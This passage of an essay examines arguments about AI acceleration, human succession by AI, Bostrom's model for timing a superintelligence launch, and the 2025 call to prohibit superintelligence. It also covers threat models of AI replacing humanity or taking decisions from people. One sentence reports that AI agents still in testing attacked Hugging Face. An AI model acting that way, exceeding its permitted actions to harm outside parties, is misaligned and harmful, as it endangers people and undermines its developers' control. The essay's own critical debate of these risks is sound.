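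Verdon and his co-authors also want to leave new technology to the market. They cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises faster when its members vary more in fitness, and infer that regulation slows progress by reducing variety. They add that society is too complex for officials to predict or control. This argument has some merit, since a hundred firms trying different approaches will often learn more than a ministry that picks one. But Fisher's theorem is about reproductive success, not quality of life, and a population adapts partly because its failures die out. That process is tolerable when the failures are companies, but not when an unsafe AI system could kill the people who were supposed to learn from its failure. And if nobody can predict how a law would affect society, accelerationists can hardly be confident about what will happen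 without one.

### Hume and Huxley

Only the last step of the argument contains the word "should". In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume remarked that writers on morals would describe how things are and then, without explanation, start saying how things ought to be. Facts about entropy can't give anyone a duty without a premise about what is good. One reader made this point in a comment on the *Notes* by imagining a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the "will of the universe" is that the nutrients in her body should go to younger living things. The doctor may be right about the chemistry, but that alone wouldn't justify refusing to treat her.

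An accelerationist can supply the missing premise by saying that more intelligence and consciousness would be good. That is a respectable view, but it makes the thermodynamics nearly irrelevant and leaves open whether a slower route would produce better minds. According to a contributor to the forum discussion *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, accelerationists who hear Hume's objection tend to reply instead that it is pointless to fight the universe because you will lose. This reply abandons the claim that people have a duty to accelerate and appeals to fate instead. If the outcome is inevitable whatever people do, Verdon's help is unnecessary.

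The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, answered a similar argument in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. Some of his contemporaries thought that because the struggle for existence had produced human beings, societies should let it continue and leave the weak to fail. Huxley replied that "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". Evolution might explain why people have both kinds of impulse, but not why one is better than the other. He concluded that societies make moral progress by combating what he called the cosmic process rather than imitating it. He later compared this to keeping a garden, where the surrounding heath would crowd out the plants if the gardener stopped work.

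Huxley went too far if he meant that we should always oppose nature. The American philosopher John Dewey objected in 1898 that the gardener is part of nature too, and uses the sun and rain instead of fighting them. But this correction doesn't help accelerationists, because the gardener still has to decide which plants to encourage, and he can't settle that by measuring which grows fastest.

### Delay and the spread of gains

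Andreessen's case depends little on the physics. He ends his manifesto by quoting the physicist David Deutsch, who says that the future is "open, not predetermined" and that we are all responsible for it. Andreessen argues more convincingly that AI could prevent many deaths from disease, pandemics and car crashes, and that markets would spread its benefits far beyond the companies that make it.

He calls it "a form of murder" to let people die by preventing the AI that would have saved them. That is too strong, since an official who holds up an untested drug is not a murderer even if the drug turns out to work. Still, regulators do overlook people who die waiting, as vaccine trials and nuclear power suggest, and anyone who wants to slow AI owes those people an answer. But if we are responsible for deaths that result from delay, we are at least as responsible for deaths that result from haste,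 so we have to estimate both.

To argue that the benefits of innovation spread widely, Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. If a claims system was worth £50 million to society, its makers would keep £1 million, and most of the rest would go to customers through lower prices. The power loom fits this pattern well, since it made cotton cloth cheaper for almost everyone. But Nordhaus was estimating an average for American business in the second half of the twentieth century, when competitors could usually copy a good idea soon. A company whose AI improved itself faster than rivals could copy it might keep much more. The average also leaves out how the losers fared, such as the handloom weavers, who were worse off even though they too could buy cheaper shirts.

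Andreessen believes that comparative advantage guarantees high employment however good machines become. This is Ricardo's principle that even someone who is better than everyone else at everything gains by trading with them. Suppose a company's AI can settle 100 claims or write 20 letters in an hour, while a clerk can settle 4 claims or write 2 letters. In the time it takes to write one letter, the AI could settle five claims and the clerk only two, so if the company can't get more computing time, it does better to have the clerk write letters. But it won't pay her more than the AI would cost for the same work. The AI could write her two letters in a tenth of an hour, so if it costs £5 an hour to run, the company will pay her at most 50p an hour. She may therefore be guaranteed work without earning enough to live on.

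Oldenburg and Papyshev observe that Andreessen presents entrepreneurs and technologists as the people who make progress happen, and regulators and sceptics as obstacles to it. Yet if the future is open, parliaments can help shape it too. Andreessen's reason for distrusting them comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central planners lack the knowledge scattered among buyers and sellers. This is a good reason for ministers not to set the price of bread, but a much weaker one for them not to require safety tests, because buyers and sellers have little incentive to find out about dangers to other people.

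### Accelerating defence

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shares much of Andreessen's optimism about technology but thinks AI is different, because it could displace people altogether. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed "d/acc" (the *d* stands for defensive, decentralised or democratic), a version of differential technological development. He wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs, faster vaccine development and software with mathematical proofs of its security.

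Buterin's main reason ought to appeal to accelerationists, because they fear central control. If a few people could easily build something that killed millions, the public would demand a government powerful enough to watch everyone. People can be safe without such a government if defence is easy. He cites Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer and helped its cantons keep governing themselves.

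Defensive technology has limits, since much of the biology that helps people make vaccines also helps them make weapons, and air filters would not stop a hostile superintelligence. In January 2025 Buterin also proposed an emergency measure that would let governments cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would need regular permission from several international bodies to keep running. Andreessen would presumably count this as the deceleration he condemns. D/acc would also not help a clerk who lost her job to a safe machine.

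### Mind children

Andreessen and Buterin both want people to stay in charge of what they build. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, didn't expect people to stay in charge. In *Mind Children* (1988) he predicted that robots as intelligent as humans would be common within fifty years, and he thought of them as our offspring. People would benefit from the robots' work for a time, he wrote, and then, like aged parents, "silently fade away". Anyone who didn't want this might be able to join the robots. Moravec imagined a robot surgeon replacing a patient's brain with a computer simulation, one layer at a time, while the patient stayed awake and noticed no change.

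At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. Musk has said that Page called him a speciesist for siding with humans, and that this was one reason he helped found OpenAI.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, said at a Toronto conference in 2023 that powerful AIs might be more like citizens than tools and might eventually become our "successors", according to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. In September 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument that succession will happen.

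1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will inevitably pass to AI, or to people whom AI has enhanced.

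All four steps of Sutton's argument are predictions or descriptions, not judgements about what would be good. No government speaks for everyone, but governments have banned reproductive cloning and limited the spread of nuclear weapons without agreeing how to run the world. To show that nobody will stop at human-level AI, Sutton needs to show that people couldn't agree even to stop there. His last step is only loosely true of human beings, since the cleverest person in a country seldom governs it. A superintelligence would have a much larger advantage, like the one people have over chimpanzees. But chimpanzees didn't design human beings or have the chance to decide what we would want.

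The conclusion is also very broad, since "succession" would cover both machines ruling an Earth without people and a parliament whose members all had brain implants. Sutton accepts that some of these outcomes would be good and others bad, so even if succession is inevitable, what matters most to people is still undecided.

He gives his approval after making the argument. In the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI*, he suggests that the universe was bound to produce AI, so we should embrace it. But death is inevitable too, and few people think that is a reason to embrace it. He gave Patel three better reasons. The first is that people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, so creating intelligence would be a great human success. The second is that, from "the point of view of the universe", designed beings are a major new stage after stars, planets and life. Finally,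 he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", so we should be open to change.

Patel replied that the Bolshevik Revolution was a change too, and that a Russian tired of the tsar would have wanted to know what kind of change he was agreeing to. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton also compares AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. That is a fair question about an AI that can suffer. But parents try to teach their children not to harm anyone, as Patel pointed out, and they don't usually have a child they expect to displace everyone else's children.

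Towards the end of the interview, Sutton said that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this very important. This is hard to reconcile with his argument that succession is inevitable. People can accept succession voluntarily only if they can refuse it, and if enough of them can refuse, it isn't inevitable. He might answer that ordinary people have never had much say, as the title of Daniel Faggella's interview with him, *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, suggests. He told Patel that most people have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons. That may be true, but nobody is entitled to take away what little power people have over their future just because it is small.

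### Siding with humanity

Nina Panickssery says in *Why I am not a successionist* that, supposing AI successors would be wiser and happier than we are, she would still prefer a future in which our actual descendants spread across the planets, even if they did so more slowly and produced less total good. Bernard Williams defended a similar loyalty to humanity in *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined benevolent, very intelligent aliens who get to know us and conclude that the universe would be better off without us. He thought the right question then would be which side we were on.

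Successionists call this preference for humans speciesism, a term the psychologist Richard Ryder coined in 1970 for discrimination based on species. The philosopher Peter Singer compared it to racism. If loyalty to white people doesn't excuse an employer who refuses to hire anyone else, the argument goes, loyalty to humans doesn't excuse us either. The charge is fair against somebody who would torture a conscious AI for fun or, as Sutton warned in Toronto, keep one as a slave, but it is much weaker against somebody who declines to be replaced. The employer wrongs people who exist and need work, whereas deciding not to build a successor wrongs nobody, because the successor doesn't exist. If conscious AIs did exist, we could still favour our own families and projects within limits, just as a mother may feed her own child first but may not steal another child's dinner.

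In *Alignment and succession* (2026), Rudolf Laine argues for loyalty using the example of a forest. A "Forest Successionist" offers to replace it with plastic plants and drones. He can supply more of whatever you say you like about the forest, such as its greenness or its birds, but you may still reasonably want to keep the forest. Laine thinks people make the same mistake as the Successionist when they choose a single measure of value. If complexity is what matters, for example, then random noise is the best possible thing under one standard definition of complexity.

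One reader replied that Laine had made it too easy, because a successionist could offer a better forest, with giant trees bearing peaches and walnuts, glowing mushrooms to light the paths, and no mosquitoes. Many people would love to visit it, but the reader wouldn't want it to replace every forest on Earth, because variety has value. That is a reason to add new kinds of mind to the world without removing the old one.

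Laine says that people may protect themselves and their descendants without having to prove that they are the best possible use of their atoms. The same reader objected that AI companies could claim this right to protect their businesses, and an AI could claim it to take over the universe. The objection fails if the right covers only what people already have, such as their lives, homes and a say in their own government, because nobody could then use it to take these things from others. But this narrower right gives little protection against a gradual handover, in which people let AIs make one decision after another because the AIs decide better, until people can no longer take the decisions back.

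Another reader felt no more attached to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to the AIs that might live then, and expected to have little in common with either. Erik Hoel feels the opposite in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, and points to a sign in Pompeii warning visitors about the dog, which still makes sense after nearly 2,000 years. People can reasonably differ about remote descendants, but succession would also affect whoever was alive at the time, and they may well not share the reader's indifference.

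### What would make a successor worthy

Many successionists agree that some successors would be worthless. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander worries that AIs might not be conscious or distinct individuals, and might have no interest in art or music. Verdon and his co-authors reply that unconscious intelligences would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. They give no evidence, and chess programs, which presumably feel nothing, already beat every human player. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* says it is unfair to accuse Verdon of not minding extinction, because Verdon thinks a world with less consciousness would be worse and trusts markets to prevent it. But customers pay for software because it works, and have no reason to pay extra for consciousness.

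The astronomer Martin Rees would make consciousness the test of whether humanity should give way to AI, to judge by the title of his interview with Faggella, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. Nobody yet knows how to apply this test. A model that has learned from human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any, and if humanity made way for machines that felt nothing, nobody would be left to regret it. Even a reliable test wouldn't show that we should step aside, since newborn babies are conscious and their grandparents don't have to leave to make room for them.

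Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, argues that the purpose of building advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor". He means an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. His position is more demanding than Sutton's because it gives a reason not to build a successor that falls short. Faggella has therefore warned against an arms race, which could produce an unworthy successor.

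Who should decide whether an AI successor is worthy? Its builders would be judging their own work, and letting everyone decide would require asking them. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that Faggella holds invitation-only meetings on the subject, and that at one of them Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, protested that AI could simply remain a tool that helps people flourish. Faggella deserves credit for letting an opponent speak, but the guests at such a meeting can't consent on behalf of anyone who wasn't there.

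Panickssery allows one exception. She thinks it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor if human extinction were nearly inevitable. If an asteroid were about to kill everyone, for instance, leaving good minds behind would take nothing from anybody. Builders can't use this defence when the successor is itself the danger, because they would be helping to cause the disaster they were using as an excuse.

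## Bostrom's case for launching superintelligence soon

Even without a catastrophe, age and disease will kill almost everyone now alive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks this is a reason to build superintelligence fairly soon. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the worry that AI could wipe out humanity, and he still thinks it might. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how large that risk would have to be before people alive today would be better off refusing it, and concludes that it would often have to be very large.

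Bostrom's argument assumes that death is inevitable, not that AI is, so his reason for building AI would be just as strong if every government could stop it tomorrow. He gives a worked argument that building it sooner would be better for the people affected, which Mechanize's founders mostly left out.

### Surgery or roulette

Opponents of the AI race often compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without it, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. The operation might kill him, but if it succeeds he will have many more years in better health. He could wait for a more skilful surgeon, though he might die first.

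Bostrom argues that humanity would not be safe if it gave up on superintelligence, unlike a Russian roulette player who puts down the gun. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Andreessen made a similar point when he called delay a form of murder, but Bostrom also counts the people haste might kill. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

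In the first of these sentences, humanity ends, whereas in the second, each of us dies but our children and grandchildren carry on. Bostrom can treat the two as comparable because he adopts a person-affecting view, which judges an act by what it does to people who exist or will exist regardless of it. In practice he counts only people alive today, so the loss of all later generations does not make extinction any worse in his analysis. He says he has left the interests of possible future people for another paper, and he also sets aside what he calls "arcane" matters, such as the moral status of digital minds.

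### The simple model

Suppose people must choose between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Bostrom assumes that without it they have 40 years left on average, and that if the launch succeeds, medicine will give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, and anyone who kept it permanently would live for about 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

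(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true if *x* is below about 97%.

The general condition is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) ÷ (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

where *m*₀ is the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence, *m*₁ is the yearly chance after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. When the yearly chance of dying never changes, life expectancy is 1 divided by that chance, so 40 years corresponds to 2.5% a year. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the threshold rises from 97% to 98.6%.

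The 97% depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the highest risk worth taking would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. The 97% also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. If people discount the future at 3% a year, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate, a year of life a century away counts for about a twentieth of a year now. Then 40 years of expected life are worth about 18 undiscounted years and 1,400 are worth only about 33, which lowers the highest risk worth taking from 97% to about 44%.

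Some readers took Bostrom to be saying that a 97% risk of extinction would be acceptable. He replied that the simple model doesn't show this and that it would be highly misleading to say so. The model shows only that, on its assumptions, launching at any risk below 97% would raise life expectancy. His answer is fair, since many things that raise life expectancy are wrong, but it means that the 97% figure alone isn't enough to decide what to do.

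### Choosing a date

People could also launch later, when safety research has made success more likely. Bostrom assumes that research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying at the old rate. If the risk has fallen to 19% and research removes a tenth of it each year, waiting another year would lower it by nearly two percentage points. But in the model 2.5% of people would die during that year, and each would lose an 81% chance of a very long life, which also comes to about two points. At that point they should launch, because the gain from waiting no longer exceeds the loss.

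Rearranging his formula gives the risk at which this happens:

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk, about 0.105 when research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The best time to launch is when the risk falls to 19%, whether it starts at 50% or 80%, though it takes longer to fall that far from a higher starting point.

The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show how the best wait changes as Bostrom adds complications. These are some of the values when research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year:

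| What the model counts | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life, all valued equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| The same, with a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| The same, with life after launch twice as good | no wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, with each extra year worth less than the last | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

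Discounting makes it better to wait longer here, because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries people hope to gain but hardly changes the value of the years they could lose soon. Expecting a better life after launch makes a shorter wait better. The last row accounts for caution about risk. Most people would refuse a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or end it, because they value the years they already expect more than the extra ones.

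Very fast and very slow safety research both favour an early launch. If the risk is 50% and research removes 90% of what remains each year, a wait of 1.7 years is long enough (counting years of life equally). If research removes only 1% a year, people should launch at once, because too many would die while waiting for very little extra safety. This second result is uncomfortable because it means that the worse we are at making AI safe, the sooner we may have reason to launch it, unless the risk is so high that launching isn't worth it at all.

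Bostrom observes, correctly, that his optimal delays are mostly modest, but even the cautious version in the last row leaves considerable danger when the delay ends. If the risk starts at 50%, people launch after 8.4 years with a 21% chance of killing everyone, which is higher than the one-in-six chance of dying in a round of Russian roulette.

The model probably also overstates the cost of waiting a few years. It gives everyone, whatever their age, a 2.5% chance of dying each year, but 62 million deaths a year is only about 0.8% of the world's population. People can have an average of 40 years left even if few die soon and many die later, as happens with ageing. With 0.8% in the formula instead of 2.5%, launching becomes best once the risk falls to about 6%, not 19%, and a starting risk of 20% justifies waiting about ten years instead of eight months. The correct wait would be somewhat shorter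 than ten years, since more of today's population will die each year as it ages.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

A year of waiting may be much more useful at one time than another. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built AGI but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it in their work. He expects progress to slow once they have solved the easier problems. His advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to pause before releasing it at full scale.

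In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away, and until then research removes 5% of the risk each year. Once AGI exists, the rate jumps to 70% a year for about four months, then falls to 25% for a year, 5% for the next five years and 2% after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause before deployment lasts 1.3 years. If people could also speed up development, they would do best to skip the five years and still pause for 1.3 years at the end. They would then launch five years earlier, at a risk of about 26% instead of 20%.

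Bostrom chose the rates for illustration, and his advice to hurry depends on them. If researchers can learn nearly as much from today's models as from AGI, the years before AGI are worth keeping. His advice also depends on people being able to pause once they reach AGI. Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, since this requires no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, much less than 1.3 years. Developers who have raced to AGI are likely to arrive close together, each with good reason to fear the others. They would need to agree on a pause beforehand, which is hard to do while racing.

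An AI system can also do harm before its developer releases it. In July, agents that OpenAI was still testing attacked Hugging Face. Bostrom says his single launch date simplifies a gradual process, but the simplification matters here because a pause before deployment can't prevent a disaster that starts in the laboratory.

Bostrom fears that a badly designed pause could be worse than none. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. A national ban might move the work to less careful countries, or into the military if the law exempted national security. Chips and algorithms would keep improving during a pause, so when it ended developers might jump to much more powerful models without having learned from the ones in between. An international ban strict enough to prevent all this might require a dangerous amount of surveillance,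 and the ban could last forever because no one anywhere would be able to show what AI could do.

Some of these warnings are more convincing than others. One critic thought most of them were straw men, and pointed out that a pause might have been too early in 2023 but was unlikely to be in 2026. Amodei reached much the same view in September. The danger that work will move abroad is again partly a reason to seek agreements with other countries. Bostrom himself thinks that if the United States and China were about equally advanced, they might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time. Inspectors would check that their biggest data centres were idle, and many people who want a pause would be very happy with such an agreement.

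### Old and young

The best launch date differs from person to person. A man of eighty may die before a cautious launch, while his granddaughter has time to wait. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict but doesn't quantify it. The table below applies his formulas to different numbers of remaining years, and only the figures for 40 years are his own. The middle column assumes that superintelligence would add only 20 years of life. The right-hand column assumes 1,400 years of life after a successful launch, a starting risk of 50%, and research that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

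| Years left without superintelligence | Highest risk worth taking for 20 more years | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 4 months |
| 40 | 33% | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 25% | 12.7 years |

If superintelligence offered 20 extra years of life but carried a 50% risk of killing everyone, a person with 10 years left would gain from launching it, because a 50% chance of 30 years is better than 10 years. A person with 60 years left would lose by trading them for a 50% chance of 80, so no single decision could be best for both.

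The true conflict is probably sharper than the formula suggests, because the formula gives a healthy 20-year-old a 1.7% chance of dying each year, more than twenty times the real one. She already has the death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to give everyone, so she gives up almost no safety by waiting a year. Unless she is unhappy with her life now, she has reason to wait for as long as research is making a useful difference and she stays healthy, which could be decades.

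Bostrom thinks prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off, favours an earlier launch. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a risky launch and more to gain, and the old and sick may not live long enough to benefit from a safer launch later. He finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though their populations are younger.

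This argument works only if the worse off would get the medicine. Suppose only one person in ten would get 1,400 years and the rest would live as before. Someone who didn't know which group she would be in could expect 176 years from a success, so her threshold would fall from 97% to 77%. Someone who knew she would be left out should accept no risk. Bostrom says that who benefits from AGI is largely a separate question from when it arrives. But a poor woman can't tell whether an early launch is in her interests without knowing whether the benefits would reach her, and a government may need time to arrange that.

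Bostrom also considers what he calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about seventy is bad but living far beyond it is not much better. On this view, the old have little to gain from a launch and the young have a great deal to lose, so the best launch date is much later. He rejects the view because he thinks people undervalue long lives only when they picture the illness and loneliness that now come with old age. He cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty or more. Over two-thirds of them would give up at most a month of a remaining year to spend the rest in excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to live, but the study didn't ask whether they would risk their grandchildren's lives to live longer.

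### Children and people not yet born

Many people would care about that more than anything else in the model. Critics on LessWrong, where Bostrom posted the paper, objected that ordinary people want more than long, pleasant lives for themselves. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. One critic said that Bostrom had in effect let a planner schedule the surgery without asking what the patient wanted.

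Bostrom discusses concern for other people, but thinks it roughly cancels out. A grandmother may prefer a later launch for her grandson's sake, and he may prefer an earlier one for hers. But the two concerns are unlikely to be equally strong. Most grandparents expect to die before their grandchildren and would think it terrible to outlive them. Many would give up their own last years to make a child safer, and few would want the child to take a large risk for them.

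The results are also sensitive to small amounts of concern for later generations. One reader tested this by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to protect those generations. When the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula has people launch after 9.4 years if they consider only themselves, which gives them a life expectancy of about 910 years and a 19% chance of extinction. If they accepted about 820 years, they could wait nearly 20 years before launching, and the chance of extinction would fall to about 6%.

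Some of the people left out will exist whatever happens with AI. About 130 million children are born each year, so after a 9.4-year wait, well over a billion children who aren't alive today would be alive at the launch. A person-affecting view that includes people who will exist anyway should count them, and because they would all be very young, most would have reason to prefer more delay.

Possible people in later centuries are a harder case, because if everyone dies, they never exist, and it is difficult to say who has been harmed. A person-affecting view explains why someone who decides not to have a child hasn't wronged the child. It also avoids a disturbing implication of counting everyone who might ever live. Their numbers could be so large that the interests of the eight billion people alive now would hardly matter, and it might be right to let all eight billion die early for a tiny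 reduction in the risk of extinction. One of Bostrom's defenders said he could not take seriously any morality that treated living people as a rounding error.

Yet it seems equally hard to believe that the end of humanity would be no worse than the deaths of the people alive at the time. Bostrom himself took the other side in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he argued that if we count future generations, even very long delays to technology can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely. The disagreement about whether to launch soon is therefore partly about population ethics, and better forecasts of AI risk would not settle it.

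When critics pressed him, Bostrom said he did not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thought it might be one part of a more complicated morality, and that philosophers can usefully work out what each part implies. He added that governments already spend far more on their present citizens than on future generations. One critic replied that governments still plan for climate change decades ahead and for nuclear waste over centuries, and that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist. The critic is right. Most people probably would not let everyone alive die for the sake of the distant future, but would accept some extra years of ordinary mortality to make sure there is one.

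### Other ways to live longer

Bostrom accepts that his results would change if medicine could save living people without superintelligence, so this possibility matters even to someone who cares only about them. If we became confident that deaths from ageing would fall by 90% within five years, he says, it might make sense to put off AGI for 50 years, because most of us would live to see it. In the scenario where AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 50%, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3 years if the death rate fell to 0.07% when AGI first exists.

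A critic complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely a breakthrough in longevity medicine is, although he models the pace of safety research in great detail. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow and that treatments might be too expensive to help most of the world soon. He may be right, but the pace depends partly on how much people spend on the research. Narrow AI systems that can design drugs but can't run a laboratory or a government might also speed it up. The surgery analogy makes this option easy to overlook because Bostrom's patient can only have the operation now, have it later or die of his disease, and can't be treated with drugs instead.

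Other critics doubted that death was the worst possible result. If a few people controlled a superintelligence, they could keep everyone else in permanent servitude, and medicine that extended lives to 1,400 years could prolong their suffering for just as long. Bostrom leaves such outcomes out of his models. Including them would lower the risk worth taking, though nobody knows by how much. He could fairly answer that poverty, illness and oppression already make many lives miserable, and that superintelligence might end them.

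### Gambling with other people's lives

The patient in the analogy risks only his own life, whereas whoever launches superintelligence would risk everyone's, including the lives of people who had refused. One critic illustrated this by replacing the gamble with a certain outcome. In a footnote, Bostrom says his probability of doom could also represent the expected fraction of humanity that dies. So in the simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than killing 97% of people for certain and giving the other 3% very long lives. Almost everybody would call the certain killing monstrous, but the gamble is worse if we care at all about humanity surviving, because it would probably leave nobody alive.

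Bostrom answered that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected numbers are the same. He also pointed out that the lottery would produce extreme inequality between the survivors and the dead, which some people object to for its own sake. The distinction between killing and allowing may help a government that decides not to ban AI, but it is much less help to a company that builds and launches the system, because the company does more than allow something to happen.

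The people who make the decision may also accept more risk than humanity should. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compared the danger of launching AGI with the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. He found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who valued their own survival should be willing to accept a higher risk. He also concluded that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the danger, presumably because a slightly safer launch could tempt a selfish developer who would otherwise have waited. A developer who also expects money and fame from success has more reason to launch early.

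The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his thinking about AI, was shocked by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" because if anyone objects that the conclusions are reckless, Bostrom can reply that he was only exploring what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for which questions they answer first, especially when misaligned AI might prevent them from ever getting to the others.

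This is partly unfair, because Bostrom states the restriction in his subtitle and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But he also offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical conclusion, and he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that it applies only if we ignore future generations. Politicians and executives are more likely to remember the slogan than the qualifications. Häggström worries in particular that Amodei will read the paper as encouragement, though Amodei has since called for a slowdown.

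Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He expects that an ordinary person would think you were crazy if you asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 she would accept for a chance of living to 1,000. A defender of the model might say that she hasn't thought it through and that launching would serve her real interests. Häggström calls this paternalism. He doesn't reject all paternalism, but he rejects taking a 95% risk of killing everyone to give them a chance of a much longer life. He concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population.

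Waiting for that majority would also harm people. Someone with a terminal illness can say that she never agreed to die so that other people could feel safer, and Bostrom is right that her complaint deserves an answer. But she is asking to expose everyone else to the risks of superintelligence along with herself, and the chance to extend her own life is not a good enough reason to do that.

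## The 2025 superintelligence statement and the question of consent

Others had already asked for something like the majority consent that Häggström wants. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that organised the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories call for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in".

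The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by its launch, according to Fortune (2025), and 71,390 by July 2026. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, an adviser to the Pope, Prince Harry, and Daron Acemoglu, one of the economists who studied the weavers.

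The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign, although Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction. Amodei's later reasons for rejecting a pause would also apply here. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the 2025 statement too vague to turn into policy. He asked how scientists could agree that superintelligence was safe before anybody had built it, and feared that governments would give one authorised body a monopoly. His question is serious if safety can be judged only once a system is finished. But regulators expect the designers of a nuclear reactor to give evidence of its safety before anyone switches it on, and they have a reason to wait if an AI developer can't offer such evidence.

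Stuart Russell, who signed, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. That describes the first condition but not the second. Even if scientists all agreed that superintelligence was safe, the public could still refuse it because people didn't want to live alongside it. The statement doesn't specify which public has to agree, how strongly, or who would measure that agreement.

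### What Americans told the pollsters

At about the same time, the Future of Life Institute released a poll, reported in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. They read a description of "superhuman AI", which mentioned that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks, and rated reasons for and against building it. When asked how it should be developed, 30% said that nobody should ever develop it, and another 34% said that developers should first confirm that they could control it and make it safe. The institute publicised the combined figure of 64%. Only 16% wanted companies to develop it in the normal way or as quickly as possible.

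Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, announced that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) shows that his figure includes everyone except the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible". He therefore counted people who were happy with normal business development, and people who weren't sure, as opponents of a race.

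Some of the other answers don't fit together well. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, but the three most popular approaches included both rules like those for medicines and rules like those for software, even though governments regulate most software far more lightly than medicines. But people who scored well on questions about what AI can already do were more likely to object to superhuman AI under current conditions (72%) than people who scored badly (49%), so ignorance doesn't explain the opposition.

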